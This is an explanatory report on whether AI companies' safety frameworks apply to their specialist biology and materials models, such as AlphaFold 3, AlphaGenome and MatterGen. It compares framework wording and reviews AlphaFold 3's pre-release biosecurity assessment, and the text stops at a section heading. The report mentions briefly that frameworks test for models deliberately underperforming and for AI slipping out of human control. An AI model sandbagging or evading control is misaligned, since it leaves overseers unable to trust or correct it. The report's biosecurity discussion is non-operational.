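# Whether frontier AI developers' safety frameworks cover their own scientific models

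## What are safety frameworks, and which scientific models do their authors build?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for responding if a model proves dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. The frameworks began as promises rather than legal duties, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as "a voluntary framework", although California and the European Union have since introduced their own rules.

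Some of the same companies also build specialist scientific models that predict the shape of a protein, analyze a stretch of DNA or propose a new crystal. Biological threats are among the main dangers the frameworks address, but whether a framework covers a company's own biology models depends on how the company defines a frontier model. Companies use this term for the models they treat as among the most capable.

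### How a framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is a good example because the company has released more well-known scientific models than any other company with a framework. The framework's process has four steps.

1. Name a severe risk. Google DeepMind lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN for short), cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and a combined category for AI that speeds up AI research or slips out of human control. For each risk, staff work out the routes by which a model could contribute to severe harm.
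2. Set a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its main ones Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, or uplift, to add to the harm one should expect "at severe scale". The comparison is with a world that has no generative AI.
3. Test the model against the threshold. Google DeepMind does this before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers try to supply the tools and computing time that outside users would probably add, since a bare model can look weaker than the systems people go on to build with it. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the real one.
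4. Apply safeguards before release. Some limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and checking who the users are. Others protect the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run and alter it without the developer.

An internal body must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, that body also needs a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. The body has wide discretion. It can consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of tools already available, so a model that matches a rival's poorly guarded one may need less protection. It can accept weaker security for the weights if it thinks the benefits of publishing them openly outweigh the risks. It can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model that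 has not been fully assessed.

The process produces extensive documentation for a general model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public in September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and has about a dozen pages on CBRN alone. Those pages cover threat modeling, the threshold assessments, outside testing, and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed.

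METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and NVIDIA's was one of the three without them. NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, so it doesn't quite make sense to ask whether one of its scientific models would cross a threshold.

### General models and scientific models

A general model, such as Gemini or Claude, learns from a very large mix of text, code and images. It takes requests in ordinary language and can do many unrelated tasks. A scientific model learns mainly from measurements. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, learned from the experimentally determined structures of about 200,000 proteins, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

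The inputs and outputs are just as narrow. *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025) introduces a Google DeepMind model of the same name that takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of properties, including where genes start and end in a given tissue and how much RNA the cell makes from them. Users can't ask it how to grow a virus, because it doesn't accept written questions.

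Scientific models are also much smaller than frontier models. Training a single AlphaGenome model took four hours. Epoch AI, a research group, collected 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including frontier language models, and found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The largest training runs for specialist biology models used about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier AI training. Epoch AI thinks data limits these models more than computing power does. If that's right, the computing power used in training is a poor guide to what a biology model can do, though several AI laws use it to pick out models for scrutiny.

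Scientific models also take more expertise to use than general models. A beginner can ask a general model a vague question and then ask it to explain the answer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that people with university-level biology may still gain more from a general model than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The user of a scientific model has to know which sequence or target to enter, how to read the resulting scores, and what to do next in a laboratory. This difference is shrinking, since a general model can now run specialist software for the user.

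### Prediction and design

Some scientific models describe a thing that the user already has, and others propose a new one.

AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome are predictive models. Given a protein and a candidate drug, AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure they form together, which helps a chemist see whether the drug fits. In one demonstration, Avsec and Latysheva gave AlphaGenome mutations that other researchers had found in leukemia patients. The model predicted that the mutations would switch on a nearby gene called TAL1, which matched the known mechanism of the disease.

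AlphaProteo and MatterGen generate designs for new proteins and materials. AlphaProteo, from Google DeepMind, starts from a target protein and proposes new proteins that should bind to it. According to Chan and colleagues, its designs for seven targets bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. MatterGen, from Microsoft, starts from a property that a researcher wants in a crystal, such as being very hard to compress, and proposes arrangements of atoms that might have it.

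Biosecurity researchers call a model a biological design tool if it proposes new proteins, DNA or other biological molecules. AlphaProteo fits this definition, but AlphaFold 3 and the crystal-design model MatterGen do not.

Prediction carries risks too, because a good predictor can sort the output of a designer or of trial and error. Avsec and Latysheva themselves suggest using AlphaGenome to guide the design of synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers reversed the objective of a drug-discovery model that normally steered away from toxic molecules, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. But designing a protein that works is far from designing an organism that spreads and kills, and Chan and colleagues treat the stages in between as separate technical achievements.

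### Which companies build both

At least five of METR's twelve companies have scientific models, or something close to one.

| Company | Model | Field | Date | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AlphaFold 3 (with Isomorphic Labs) | Prediction: structures of proteins with other molecules | May 2024 | Free web server; code, plus weights on request for academics, from November 2024 |
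| Google DeepMind | AlphaProteo | Design: proteins that bind a target | September 2024 | No public release |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaGenome | Prediction: gene regulation | June 2025 | API for non-commercial use; weights from January 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaGenome 2 | Prediction: gene regulation by cell type | November 2026 | API; weights planned |
| Microsoft | MatterGen | Design: inorganic crystals | Paper December 2023; model January 2025 | Public code and weights |
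| Meta | ESM-2 | Prediction: protein structure and properties | 2022 | Public code and weights |
| Meta | UMA | Prediction: energies and forces in molecules and materials | May 2025 | Weights for users who accept a license |
| NVIDIA | La-Proteina | Design: proteins | July 2025 | Public code and weights |
| OpenAI | GPT-4b micro | Design: re-engineered proteins | August 2025 | No public release |
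| OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind | Reasoning across the life sciences | April 2026 | Trusted access |

An API lets outsiders query a model while the developer keeps the weights, so the developer can still monitor use or cut someone off, which it can't do once the weights are public. Google DeepMind has tended to start with restricted access and loosen it later. Anyone can now download the first AlphaGenome from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after accepting non-commercial terms. The site processes these requests immediately. *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) announced the successor on November 11, 2026. PyTorchKR's *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, says the new model's weights should be released once the paper is published in a journal.

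Meta's ESM-2 may be the most widely adapted of these developers' scientific models. Epoch AI counted 253 biology models that researchers had made by adapting an existing one, and 58 started from ESM-2.

GPT-Rosalind does not fit the definition of a scientific model neatly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) calls it a "frontier reasoning model", and it works in language, so it is a general model tuned for biology. OpenAI offers it through trusted access, which means the company first checks an organization's identity and intended use, a much stricter requirement than ticking a box on Hugging Face. GPT-4b micro fits the definition better because OpenAI made it by training a small language model further, mostly on protein sequences. Anthropic has no entry because its Claude models are general ones, though NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes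 that the company has bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery startup.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 on May 8, 2024, nine days before *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set out the first version of its framework. The company aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025, and AlphaProteo came out in between. ESM-2 and MatterGen both predate the frameworks that their developers, Meta and Microsoft, published in February 2025. It would be unfair to read much into the absence of a framework assessment for any of these four models at launch. AlphaGenome and AlphaGenome 2 are better tests, since Google DeepMind released both with a framework already in force.

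Three other developers often come up in this subject, and none is on METR's list. Isomorphic Labs is a drug-discovery company owned by Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. The two built AlphaFold 3 together, and in July 2026 they started a joint program on biological threats, which International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Is Preparing For AI's Biggest Risk* (2026) describes. They are still separate companies, so a promise by one does not automatically bind the other. The Arc Institute is a nonprofit research institute that built Evo 2, a large model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences, with help from NVIDIA. EvolutionaryScale, which former Meta researchers founded, built ESM3. Meta built the similarly named ESM-2 but was not the developer of ESM3, and EvolutionaryScale now belongs to the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organization. Epoch AI found that universities produce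 the vast majority of publicly documented biology models.

### Two meanings of "covered"

Saying that a framework covers AlphaFold 3 could mean that the framework's text applies to the model. In that case, the company has committed in advance to test the model against its published thresholds and, if the model reaches one, to put safeguards in place before release.

They could also mean that the model received a comparable review, whatever the company called it. Epoch AI distinguishes two forms of review. A risk assessment is a formal process before the decision to release, such as threat modeling or consulting biosecurity experts. An evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous. To be comparable to a framework, either one should cover severe harm and be able to change the release.

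A model can be covered in the second sense but not the first. For example, a company might consult outside experts about a protein model and follow their advice to withhold the weights, without applying its safety framework. People who wanted a careful review would have got one, but they would have no assurance about the next model, because the company would be free to skip the review.

Published reviews of specialist models are rare. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of the models in its database. Frontier language models made up 60% of those, leaving roughly a dozen models of all other kinds combined. The number actually reviewed is probably somewhat higher, since a company can review a model and publish nothing about it.

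## Which models do the frameworks say they cover?

Most of the frameworks cover only general models. Google DeepMind's current wording does not cover AlphaGenome, AlphaFold 3 or AlphaProteo, although the company can still choose to assess them. OpenAI and Anthropic use looser wording that could cover a specialist biology model. The main exception is G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, which plans in its framework to test models trained on DNA, protein and chemical data.

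### Google DeepMind's definition

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that it was still the newest edition in late September and calls its scope "narrow by design". The scope is narrow because of how the glossary defines a frontier AI model. Such a model must have learned from a large data set, display "significant generality", be able to perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks" and have "high-impact capabilities". The definition adds that its "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities near or exceed those of other Google models". Agentic capabilities are the ones a model needs to pursue a goal over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing errors.

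This definition matters because Google DeepMind promises its pre-release test against the danger thresholds, which it calls a critical capability assessment, only for new frontier models.

The earlier versions had no glossary. Google DeepMind's version 1.0, from May 2024, addressed the risks of "future foundation models" without defining the phrase. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The rest of the document makes it hard to argue that the phrase covered any scientific models, even though biologists also apply the term to models of DNA and proteins. The company planned to retest its models whenever their "effective compute" grew sixfold, a measure of progress that suits large language models. It justified the threshold for helping amateurs build biological weapons by describing a language model that suggests attack strategies or gives detailed instructions.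 The rationale for a separate threshold, on helping experts develop new biological threats, didn't mention language models, but that threshold was gone by version 3.0.

Version 2.0 followed in February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes it as a set of capability thresholds with tests and safeguards, plus an approach to deceptive AI. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind used "frontier AI models" throughout without defining the term. To decide whether an updated model needed a new risk assessment, staff would look at abilities such as coding, reasoning and performance across languages. Those would be poor tests for a genome model, so the glossary in version 3.1 probably reflects what the company already meant and didn't narrow the framework's scope.

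Google DeepMind opened the first AlphaGenome to outside users in June 2025, under version 2.0 of its framework, and released the weights in January 2026, under version 3.0. Of the company's scientific models, only AlphaGenome 2 came out after the company had a written definition. For the first AlphaGenome, one can say at most that it fell outside what Google DeepMind seems to have intended to cover.

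The glossary's phrasing closely resembles the definitions of general AI models in California's and the European Union's AI laws. That suggests lawyers wanted the framework to match Google DeepMind's legal duties, and the exclusion of scientific models may be a by-product of this rather than a considered judgment that they are safe. The same edition also added a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, though these too apply only to frontier models.

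### AlphaGenome, clause by clause

Here is how AlphaGenome does on each part of the definition.

1. "Trained on a large data set." AlphaGenome passes. It learned from large public collections of laboratory measurements on human and mouse cells. The framework sets no minimum size, and a biologist would call this a lot of data, though it is small next to the text that Gemini learned from.
2. "Significant generality." It most likely fails. AlphaGenome is unusually general for a genomics model, since it replaces a number of older tools that each predicted one thing. But it has no ability outside gene regulation, and the word "generality" in a policy about frontier AI presumably refers to more than one branch of biology.
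3. "A wide range of distinctive tasks." This one is arguable. Besides gene activity, the model predicts how the cell edits RNA and which parts of the DNA touch each other. Someone who wanted to bring it into scope could count these as different tasks. Someone who didn't could reply that they are all one task, which is to read DNA and predict measurements.
4. "High-impact capabilities." The glossary doesn't define the phrase, so there is no way to give a firm answer. If it means capabilities that could cause severe harm, staff would have to assess AlphaGenome to find out whether it had any, and the definition is supposed to settle whether they need to do that assessment.
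5. General agentic and reasoning capabilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models." AlphaGenome clearly fails. It can't make a plan, use a tool or answer a question. Its score on any test of general reasoning would be zero, or more accurately there would be no way to give it the test.

The last clause excludes AlphaGenome, AlphaFold 3 and AlphaProteo, because on any plausible reading none of them reasons nearly as well as Gemini. Someone arguing for wider coverage could dispute the second, third and fourth clauses, and might be right about one or two of them, but the last clause would still exclude these models.

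A scientific model wouldn't meet the definition by getting better at biology. Suppose Google DeepMind built a successor to AlphaProteo that could reliably design a new toxin. It would still have no general reasoning ability, so it would be no closer to meeting the definition than AlphaProteo is today. The framework considers how dangerous a model is only after the definition has sorted models by how general they are. This order works badly for a model that is dangerous in one narrow way, though it makes sense if danger comes mainly from general ability.

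Every framework needs some cutoff, because a company like Google trains huge numbers of models, and many of them, such as spam filters, don't need a biosecurity review. But a company could base the cutoff on whether a model has a realistic chance of reaching one of its danger thresholds, rather than on how general the model is. That would exempt spam filters just as quickly.

The definition also determines what counts as the same model. Google DeepMind treats different versions as one model if their basic abilities come mostly from the same original training run. A version of Gemini tuned for biology would therefore fall under the framework as Gemini. AlphaGenome had its own training run, so an assessment of Gemini does not cover it.

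### The optional route for other models

Version 3.1 does let Google DeepMind assess a model that doesn't meet the definition. The company "may" apply what it calls a material capability change assessment to models "not on the frontier", to see whether they need the full critical capability assessment. Version 3.0 had no such provision. The change log doesn't list the addition separately, and mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

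Staff would first screen the model by looking at its origin, its size, the type of data it handles and its performance on general benchmarks. If this raised a concern, they would test the model against the danger thresholds, as they do with a new Gemini.

The screening step doesn't suit scientific models very well. It mainly compares a new version of a model with the last fully assessed version, and a genome model may have no such predecessor. AlphaGenome is small by the standards of frontier AI and can't be tested on the general benchmarks. Of the characteristics Google DeepMind names, the type of data is the most promising, because a reviewer might reasonably decide that any model handling DNA or protein sequences deserves a closer look. The framework allows that decision but doesn't require it. The drafters seem to have had smaller or cheaper language models in mind, which would explain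 the choice of screening criteria.

The glossary gives a single definition for "Frontier AI Models or Models", so every "model" in the document is supposed to be a frontier model. Read literally, this makes the optional route contradictory, because it would apply to frontier models that are not on the frontier. The intended meaning is clear, but the drafting slip suggests that other models got little attention.

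Outsiders also can't tell whether Google DeepMind has ever used the route on a scientific model, such as a genome model, because the company doesn't commit to publishing screening results. Its only specific statement about disclosure is that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards haven't dealt with.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also state that its approaches and mitigations "are not exclusive to models where we believe a severe risk could arise". They belong to a wider set of safety practices across Google, which also deal with risks the framework leaves out. A protein model could therefore get threat modeling or outside testing without being a frontier model. But the statement doesn't identify any model or test, and the company could do nothing for AlphaGenome without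 contradicting it. It supports the idea that scientific models may have had a comparable review, but confirming this requires checking each model's record.

Google DeepMind describes the framework in similar terms on its public safety page. It calls its "most powerful foundation models" frontier models and presents the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro as an example of the results. A reader would correctly conclude that the framework is about Gemini.

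### The wording agreed in Seoul

Like Google DeepMind's framework, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are restricted to general models. They define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which is why so many of the documents date from that month.

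The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the first of these summits in November 2023, was broader. Its description of frontier AI also began with general-purpose models, but it included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A protein-design model with dangerous abilities fits that phrase. The Seoul definition omitted the phrase six months later, and the commitments give no reason. Governments signed the Bletchley text as a statement of concern, whereas the companies in Seoul were making promises and so had an obvious reason to prefer a narrower definition. Whether that explains the omission is a guess.

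The industry has mostly kept to the Seoul reading. The Frontier Model Forum, a group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety, has stated that "frontier AI" refers primarily to language models. "Primarily" leaves some room for other kinds of model, but these companies write the frameworks, so their shared understanding of the term is a good guide to what "frontier model" means in a framework that doesn't define it.

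A company can therefore keep all its Seoul commitments without ever assessing a scientific model. Google signed the commitments, and leaving AlphaGenome out of its framework doesn't break them. Critics who think the exclusion is a mistake are objecting to what the companies promised.

In the Seoul definition, the signatories compared a model with the most advanced models from any developer, but Google DeepMind compares it with other Google models. Google's best general model would therefore still be in scope if Google fell well behind its rivals. The change doesn't affect scientific models, because they lack general abilities by either comparison.

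### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two documents with different scopes. Its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, one of them biological and chemical, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. Scope depends mostly on those thresholds: the framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. The leading examples are frontier models and powerful agents, but a model doesn't have to be general-purpose to be covered.

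OpenAI's wording sets the cutoff by danger, as Google DeepMind's could have done. A protein model that might plausibly help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen would be in scope, however bad it was at everything else. GPT-4b micro, OpenAI's protein-engineering model, would be out of scope if staff saw no plausible way for it to reach a threshold. But someone has to make that judgment before any testing, and OpenAI makes it internally. A company that assumed specialist models were harmless could exclude all of them without changing the framework's text.

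Other parts of the document also fit general models better than specialist ones. OpenAI describes the biological and chemical category as a model's ability to widen access to research and skills, "including access to expert knowledge and assistance with laboratory work", which describes a tutor or a lab assistant. OpenAI also tracks a capability only if it can identify a path to severe harm that frontier AI would enable. This language doesn't exclude specialist models, but a reviewer who started from it would think of ChatGPT first.

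OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet legal requirements. It covers whatever California's law defines as a frontier model and whatever the European Union treats as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Both definitions require generality and refer to the computing power used in training. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, by contrast, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds", which matters for biology models because they use far less computing power than language models.

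The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The governance framework concerns risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance framework therefore has the lower threshold but covers fewer kinds of model, while the Preparedness Framework could cover a protein model but concerns only much larger disasters. A specialist model that might contribute to an attack killing a few hundred people could fall outside both.

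When OpenAI (2026) introduced the governance framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra had met the threshold, and still linked to the April 2025 edition of the framework. A general model's hacking ability prompted the revision, so there is no particular reason to expect the new text to say more about biology models.

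### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) words its scope the most broadly of the three, at least for public releases. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on Anthropic's policy page in early December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models and the safeguards on them. The report must cover "all publicly deployed models", whether or not they are general or near the frontier, and Anthropic must describe each model's abilities, testing and safeguards.

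If Anthropic publicly released a protein-design model, its next Risk Report would have to include it. Until recently this was purely theoretical, because Claude models are general-purpose. Anthropic's purchase of the drug-discovery startup Coefficient Bio makes it slightly less theoretical.

A specialist model could easily be on the market for several months before Anthropic's policy required the company to publish anything about it. A Risk Report can come out months after a release, and Anthropic promises an earlier analysis only if the new model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It is unclear how this test would apply to a protein model, which would be far better than Claude at one thing and useless at nearly everything else.

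The other weakness concerns models that Anthropic keeps for internal use. The policy covers an internal model only if it poses risks from misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or from automated research, and only if those risks are well above those in a previous report. It doesn't include biological misuse. A drug-discovery company would have good commercial reasons to keep its best protein-design tool in-house, and the policy wouldn't require Anthropic to report on the tool, however dangerous its designs might be. The exclusion is understandable because few people have access to an internal tool, but someone could still steal the weights or misuse the tool from inside the company, and the exclusion leaves out some of the scientific models this report is about.

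### The other frameworks

The remaining companies generally follow the Seoul approach. Some of their frameworks state generality as a condition, while those marked "in effect" in the table don't state it but rely on tests or thresholds that only a general model could meet.

| Framework | Models it covers | Must the model be general? | Specialist scientific models named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Models whose general reasoning and agentic abilities are near or above those of other Google models | Yes | No |
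| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Models that California's and the EU's frontier AI rules cover | Yes, through the legal definitions | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones | No | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | General-purpose generative models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Yes | No |
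| Microsoft, February 2025 | Its most capable models, which it finds with general benchmarks | In effect | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Its new frontier models | In effect | No |
| NVIDIA, February 2025 | Models it sorts by capability, intended use and autonomy | Not for the risk score | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Its Grok models and similar ones | In effect | No |
| G42, February 2025 | Frontier models, with tests planned for models trained on biological or chemical data | No | Yes |

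A framework's tests can exclude a model even if its definitions don't. Microsoft screens its models with benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, and looks more closely at those that do well. Its crystal-design model, MatterGen, can't take any of these tests, so it could never trigger the closer inspection. Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons concerns models that give non-experts interactive, expert-level instruction, and xAI measures biological risk largely with written questions. Neither would cover a model that works in amino acids rather than text.

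Meta's definition excludes ESM-2 and UMA more directly, because neither is a general-purpose generative model. Meta has published the weights of both, which makes them among the most widely available scientific models from any company with a framework.

NVIDIA's framework is harder to classify. One could apply its risk score, as written, to the protein designer La-Proteina. La-Proteina would probably be rated low-risk on autonomy, since it takes no actions, and its intended use is medical research. The scoring method can therefore be used for a specialist model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will check specifically for severe biological misuse.

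### G42's exception

G42 signed the Seoul commitments along with the others and published its framework in the same month as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but its framework also addresses specialist models. The company plans to evaluate models trained on DNA, protein and chemical data, in addition to testing language models.

The passage is short, in a fairly short document, and a plan to run tests is weaker than a commitment to withhold a model that does badly on them. G42 may have thought of the issue because of its business. It is a major owner of M42, a healthcare company that runs a program to sequence the genomes of the United Arab Emirates' citizens, so it routinely works with biological data. But familiarity with biology can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind, whose researchers won a Nobel Prize for protein-structure prediction, didn't include anything similar.

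G42's framework uses the same basic structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards as the other companies' frameworks, and adds a type of model to the list of things it will test. This undercuts one possible defense of the narrower texts, that a safety framework has to be about general models because the methods don't carry over to anything else. It is harder to say whether good tests for such models exist, but a company could include the models in its scope before settling that question. Several frameworks already do this for other risks. Google DeepMind, for example, labels its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" and expects to revise it.

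### How much the wording binds a company

A framework can cover a model and still leave much of the company's risk management vague or unstated. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded twelve frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic's the highest. They measure what each company put in writing, not how carefully it tests its models. They also depend on how demanding the criteria are, and a young field was bound to compare poorly with aviation or nuclear power. Even so, the highest-scoring framework was vague about, or left out, most of what SaferAI looked for.

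The companies fill the gaps with their own judgment. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That officer would presumably settle any dispute over whether a protein-design tool counted as a publicly deployed model.

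This discretion means that a company with a narrow definition can still review a protein model thoroughly, as Google DeepMind's optional route permits, and a company with a broad one can stop once it decides that the model has no plausible path to severe harm. The difference in wording still affects disclosure, because Anthropic would have to publish an account of a protein model it had released and Google DeepMind would not have to.

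The wording can also change quickly. Google DeepMind has published four editions in 23 months, and Anthropic published five between February and July 2026. To publish another, Anthropic needs only to consult the trust that helps oversee the company and get its board's approval. Any of these companies could bring its scientific models into scope with a sentence or two in the next edition, and remove them in the one after.

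## What review did AlphaFold 3 receive?

Google DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold 3 for biological risks before announcing the model in May 2024. This review was separate from the safety framework, which the company published nine days later. Google DeepMind described the review in a short paper but never published the assessment itself, so outsiders know roughly what the reviewers did but can't judge the quality of the work. In November 2024, the company began letting academics download the model's weights, and nothing public shows that anyone applied the framework to that decision.

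### The review before launch

The main record of the review is *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, a seven-page paper by Griffin, Howard and colleagues published with the model on May 8, 2024. Its authors include John Jumper and Pushmeet Kohli, two of the senior people behind AlphaFold, so the paper is the company's account of its own decision.

Griffin and colleagues list seven measures. Some of them, such as free tutorials for scientists, have little to do with whether the model was safe to release. These are the ones that amount to a review:

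- An internal team, together with the AlphaFold developers and outside experts, wrote an Ethics and Safety Assessment. It set out the possible risks and benefits of the model, with their likelihood and impact.
- Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, another internal body, reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release.
- The company consulted more than 50 experts in fields ranging from DNA synthesis to virology and national security.
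- Staff compared AlphaFold 3 with what people could already use, including other AI biology tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have determined by experiment.

The figure of 50 experts covers the whole of AlphaFold's development, not just AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind began thinking about biosecurity in 2020, when it was working on AlphaFold 2, so some of those experts may never have considered a model that could predict how proteins interact with DNA or drugs. Griffin and colleagues don't say how many advised on AlphaFold 3.

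Even so, very few biology models had received this much attention. Before release, the reviewers considered severe harm, including the worry that AI could help someone engineer a more transmissible pathogen. It is harder to tell whether the review could have changed the release. The Council presumably had the power to delay or restrict it, but the company has given no example of a change the Council asked for. The only visible safeguard against misuse was a block on some viral proteins, which Griffin and colleagues present as an experiment to benefit riskier future models.

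### The case for releasing it

Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 could be "safely released" and brought no "material uplift in risk" compared with other leading, readily available structure predictors. This conclusion concerns marginal risk, so a fairly dangerous model could pass the same test if existing tools were about as dangerous. Google DeepMind's current framework sets a harder test for general models by comparing them with a world without generative AI.

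There was good evidence that much similar information was already public. The Protein Data Bank includes structures from viruses and other pathogens, and Google DeepMind had already put 200 million predicted structures in a free database. But the company also publicly claimed that AlphaFold 3 was 50 percent more accurate than earlier methods at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). AlphaFold 2 couldn't predict those interactions.

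A model can be much more useful without being much more dangerous. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, pointed out soon after the launch that a better structure "does not take you directly to a drug". It presumably doesn't take anyone directly to a weapon either, since most of the hard work would remain. This is probably the best argument for the company's conclusion. But the comparison with the Protein Data Bank doesn't establish that conclusion, because the archive holds structures that scientists have already solved, and AlphaFold 3 is meant to predict the ones they haven't.

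Griffin and colleagues also argued that AlphaFold, unlike a language model, can't tell a novice where to find a toxin or why an experiment failed. It also isn't a biological design tool, the kind of specialist model that biosecurity experts worried about most. They accepted that AlphaFold shares an "intellectual lineage" with design models and had helped advance that field, but thought it was different enough to need its own approach to biosecurity.

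AlphaFold 3 doesn't propose designs, but people who design proteins can use its predictions to sort their candidates, so the distinction is less reassuring than it sounds. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, noted that researchers had extended AlphaFold 2's open code for "new methods and applications in protein design". More recently, AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California planned to use AlphaFold 3 in designing antibodies, including one against the virus family that contains Ebola. That work is defensive, but it shows that AlphaFold 3 can be part of a design process.

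Griffin and colleagues seem to have been aware of this, since their list of future work includes moving from the risks of single technologies to the risks of "suites of biotechnologies". So the 2024 conclusion was mainly about AlphaFold 3 by itself, and the company left for later the harder question of what someone could do with AlphaFold 3 and a protein design tool together.

Jumper gave a slightly different account of the decision. According to GEN, he told the press that the benefits to science far outweighed the model's marginal biosecurity risks. Weighing benefits against risks could justify a release that did add to the risk. According to the paper, there was no material added risk to weigh. Both accounts could be true of AlphaFold 3, but they would lead to different decisions about a more dangerous model, and it isn't clear which standard the Council used.

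### What Google DeepMind kept private

Google DeepMind didn't publish the Ethics and Safety Assessment or name the experts, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or a few objected. Griffin and colleagues report no test results, such as whether a biologist could use the model for something dangerous, and it isn't clear that anyone ran such a test. They also don't say what level of risk would have stopped the release.

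Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how to misuse a biology model could be dangerous, and experts who work in national security may not want to be named. But the company could have said, without helping an attacker, how many of the experts considered AlphaFold 3, whether any opposed the release, and what finding would have stopped it.

The missing threshold is the biggest difference from a framework assessment, for which Google DeepMind sets thresholds in advance. In the AlphaFold 3 review, the company could decide what counted as "material" after seeing what the model could do. There is no evidence that it chose a standard to suit the result, but outsiders could not have known if it had.

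At first they couldn't check the conclusion by running the model themselves at scale either, because Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code or weights.

### The server and its block on viral proteins

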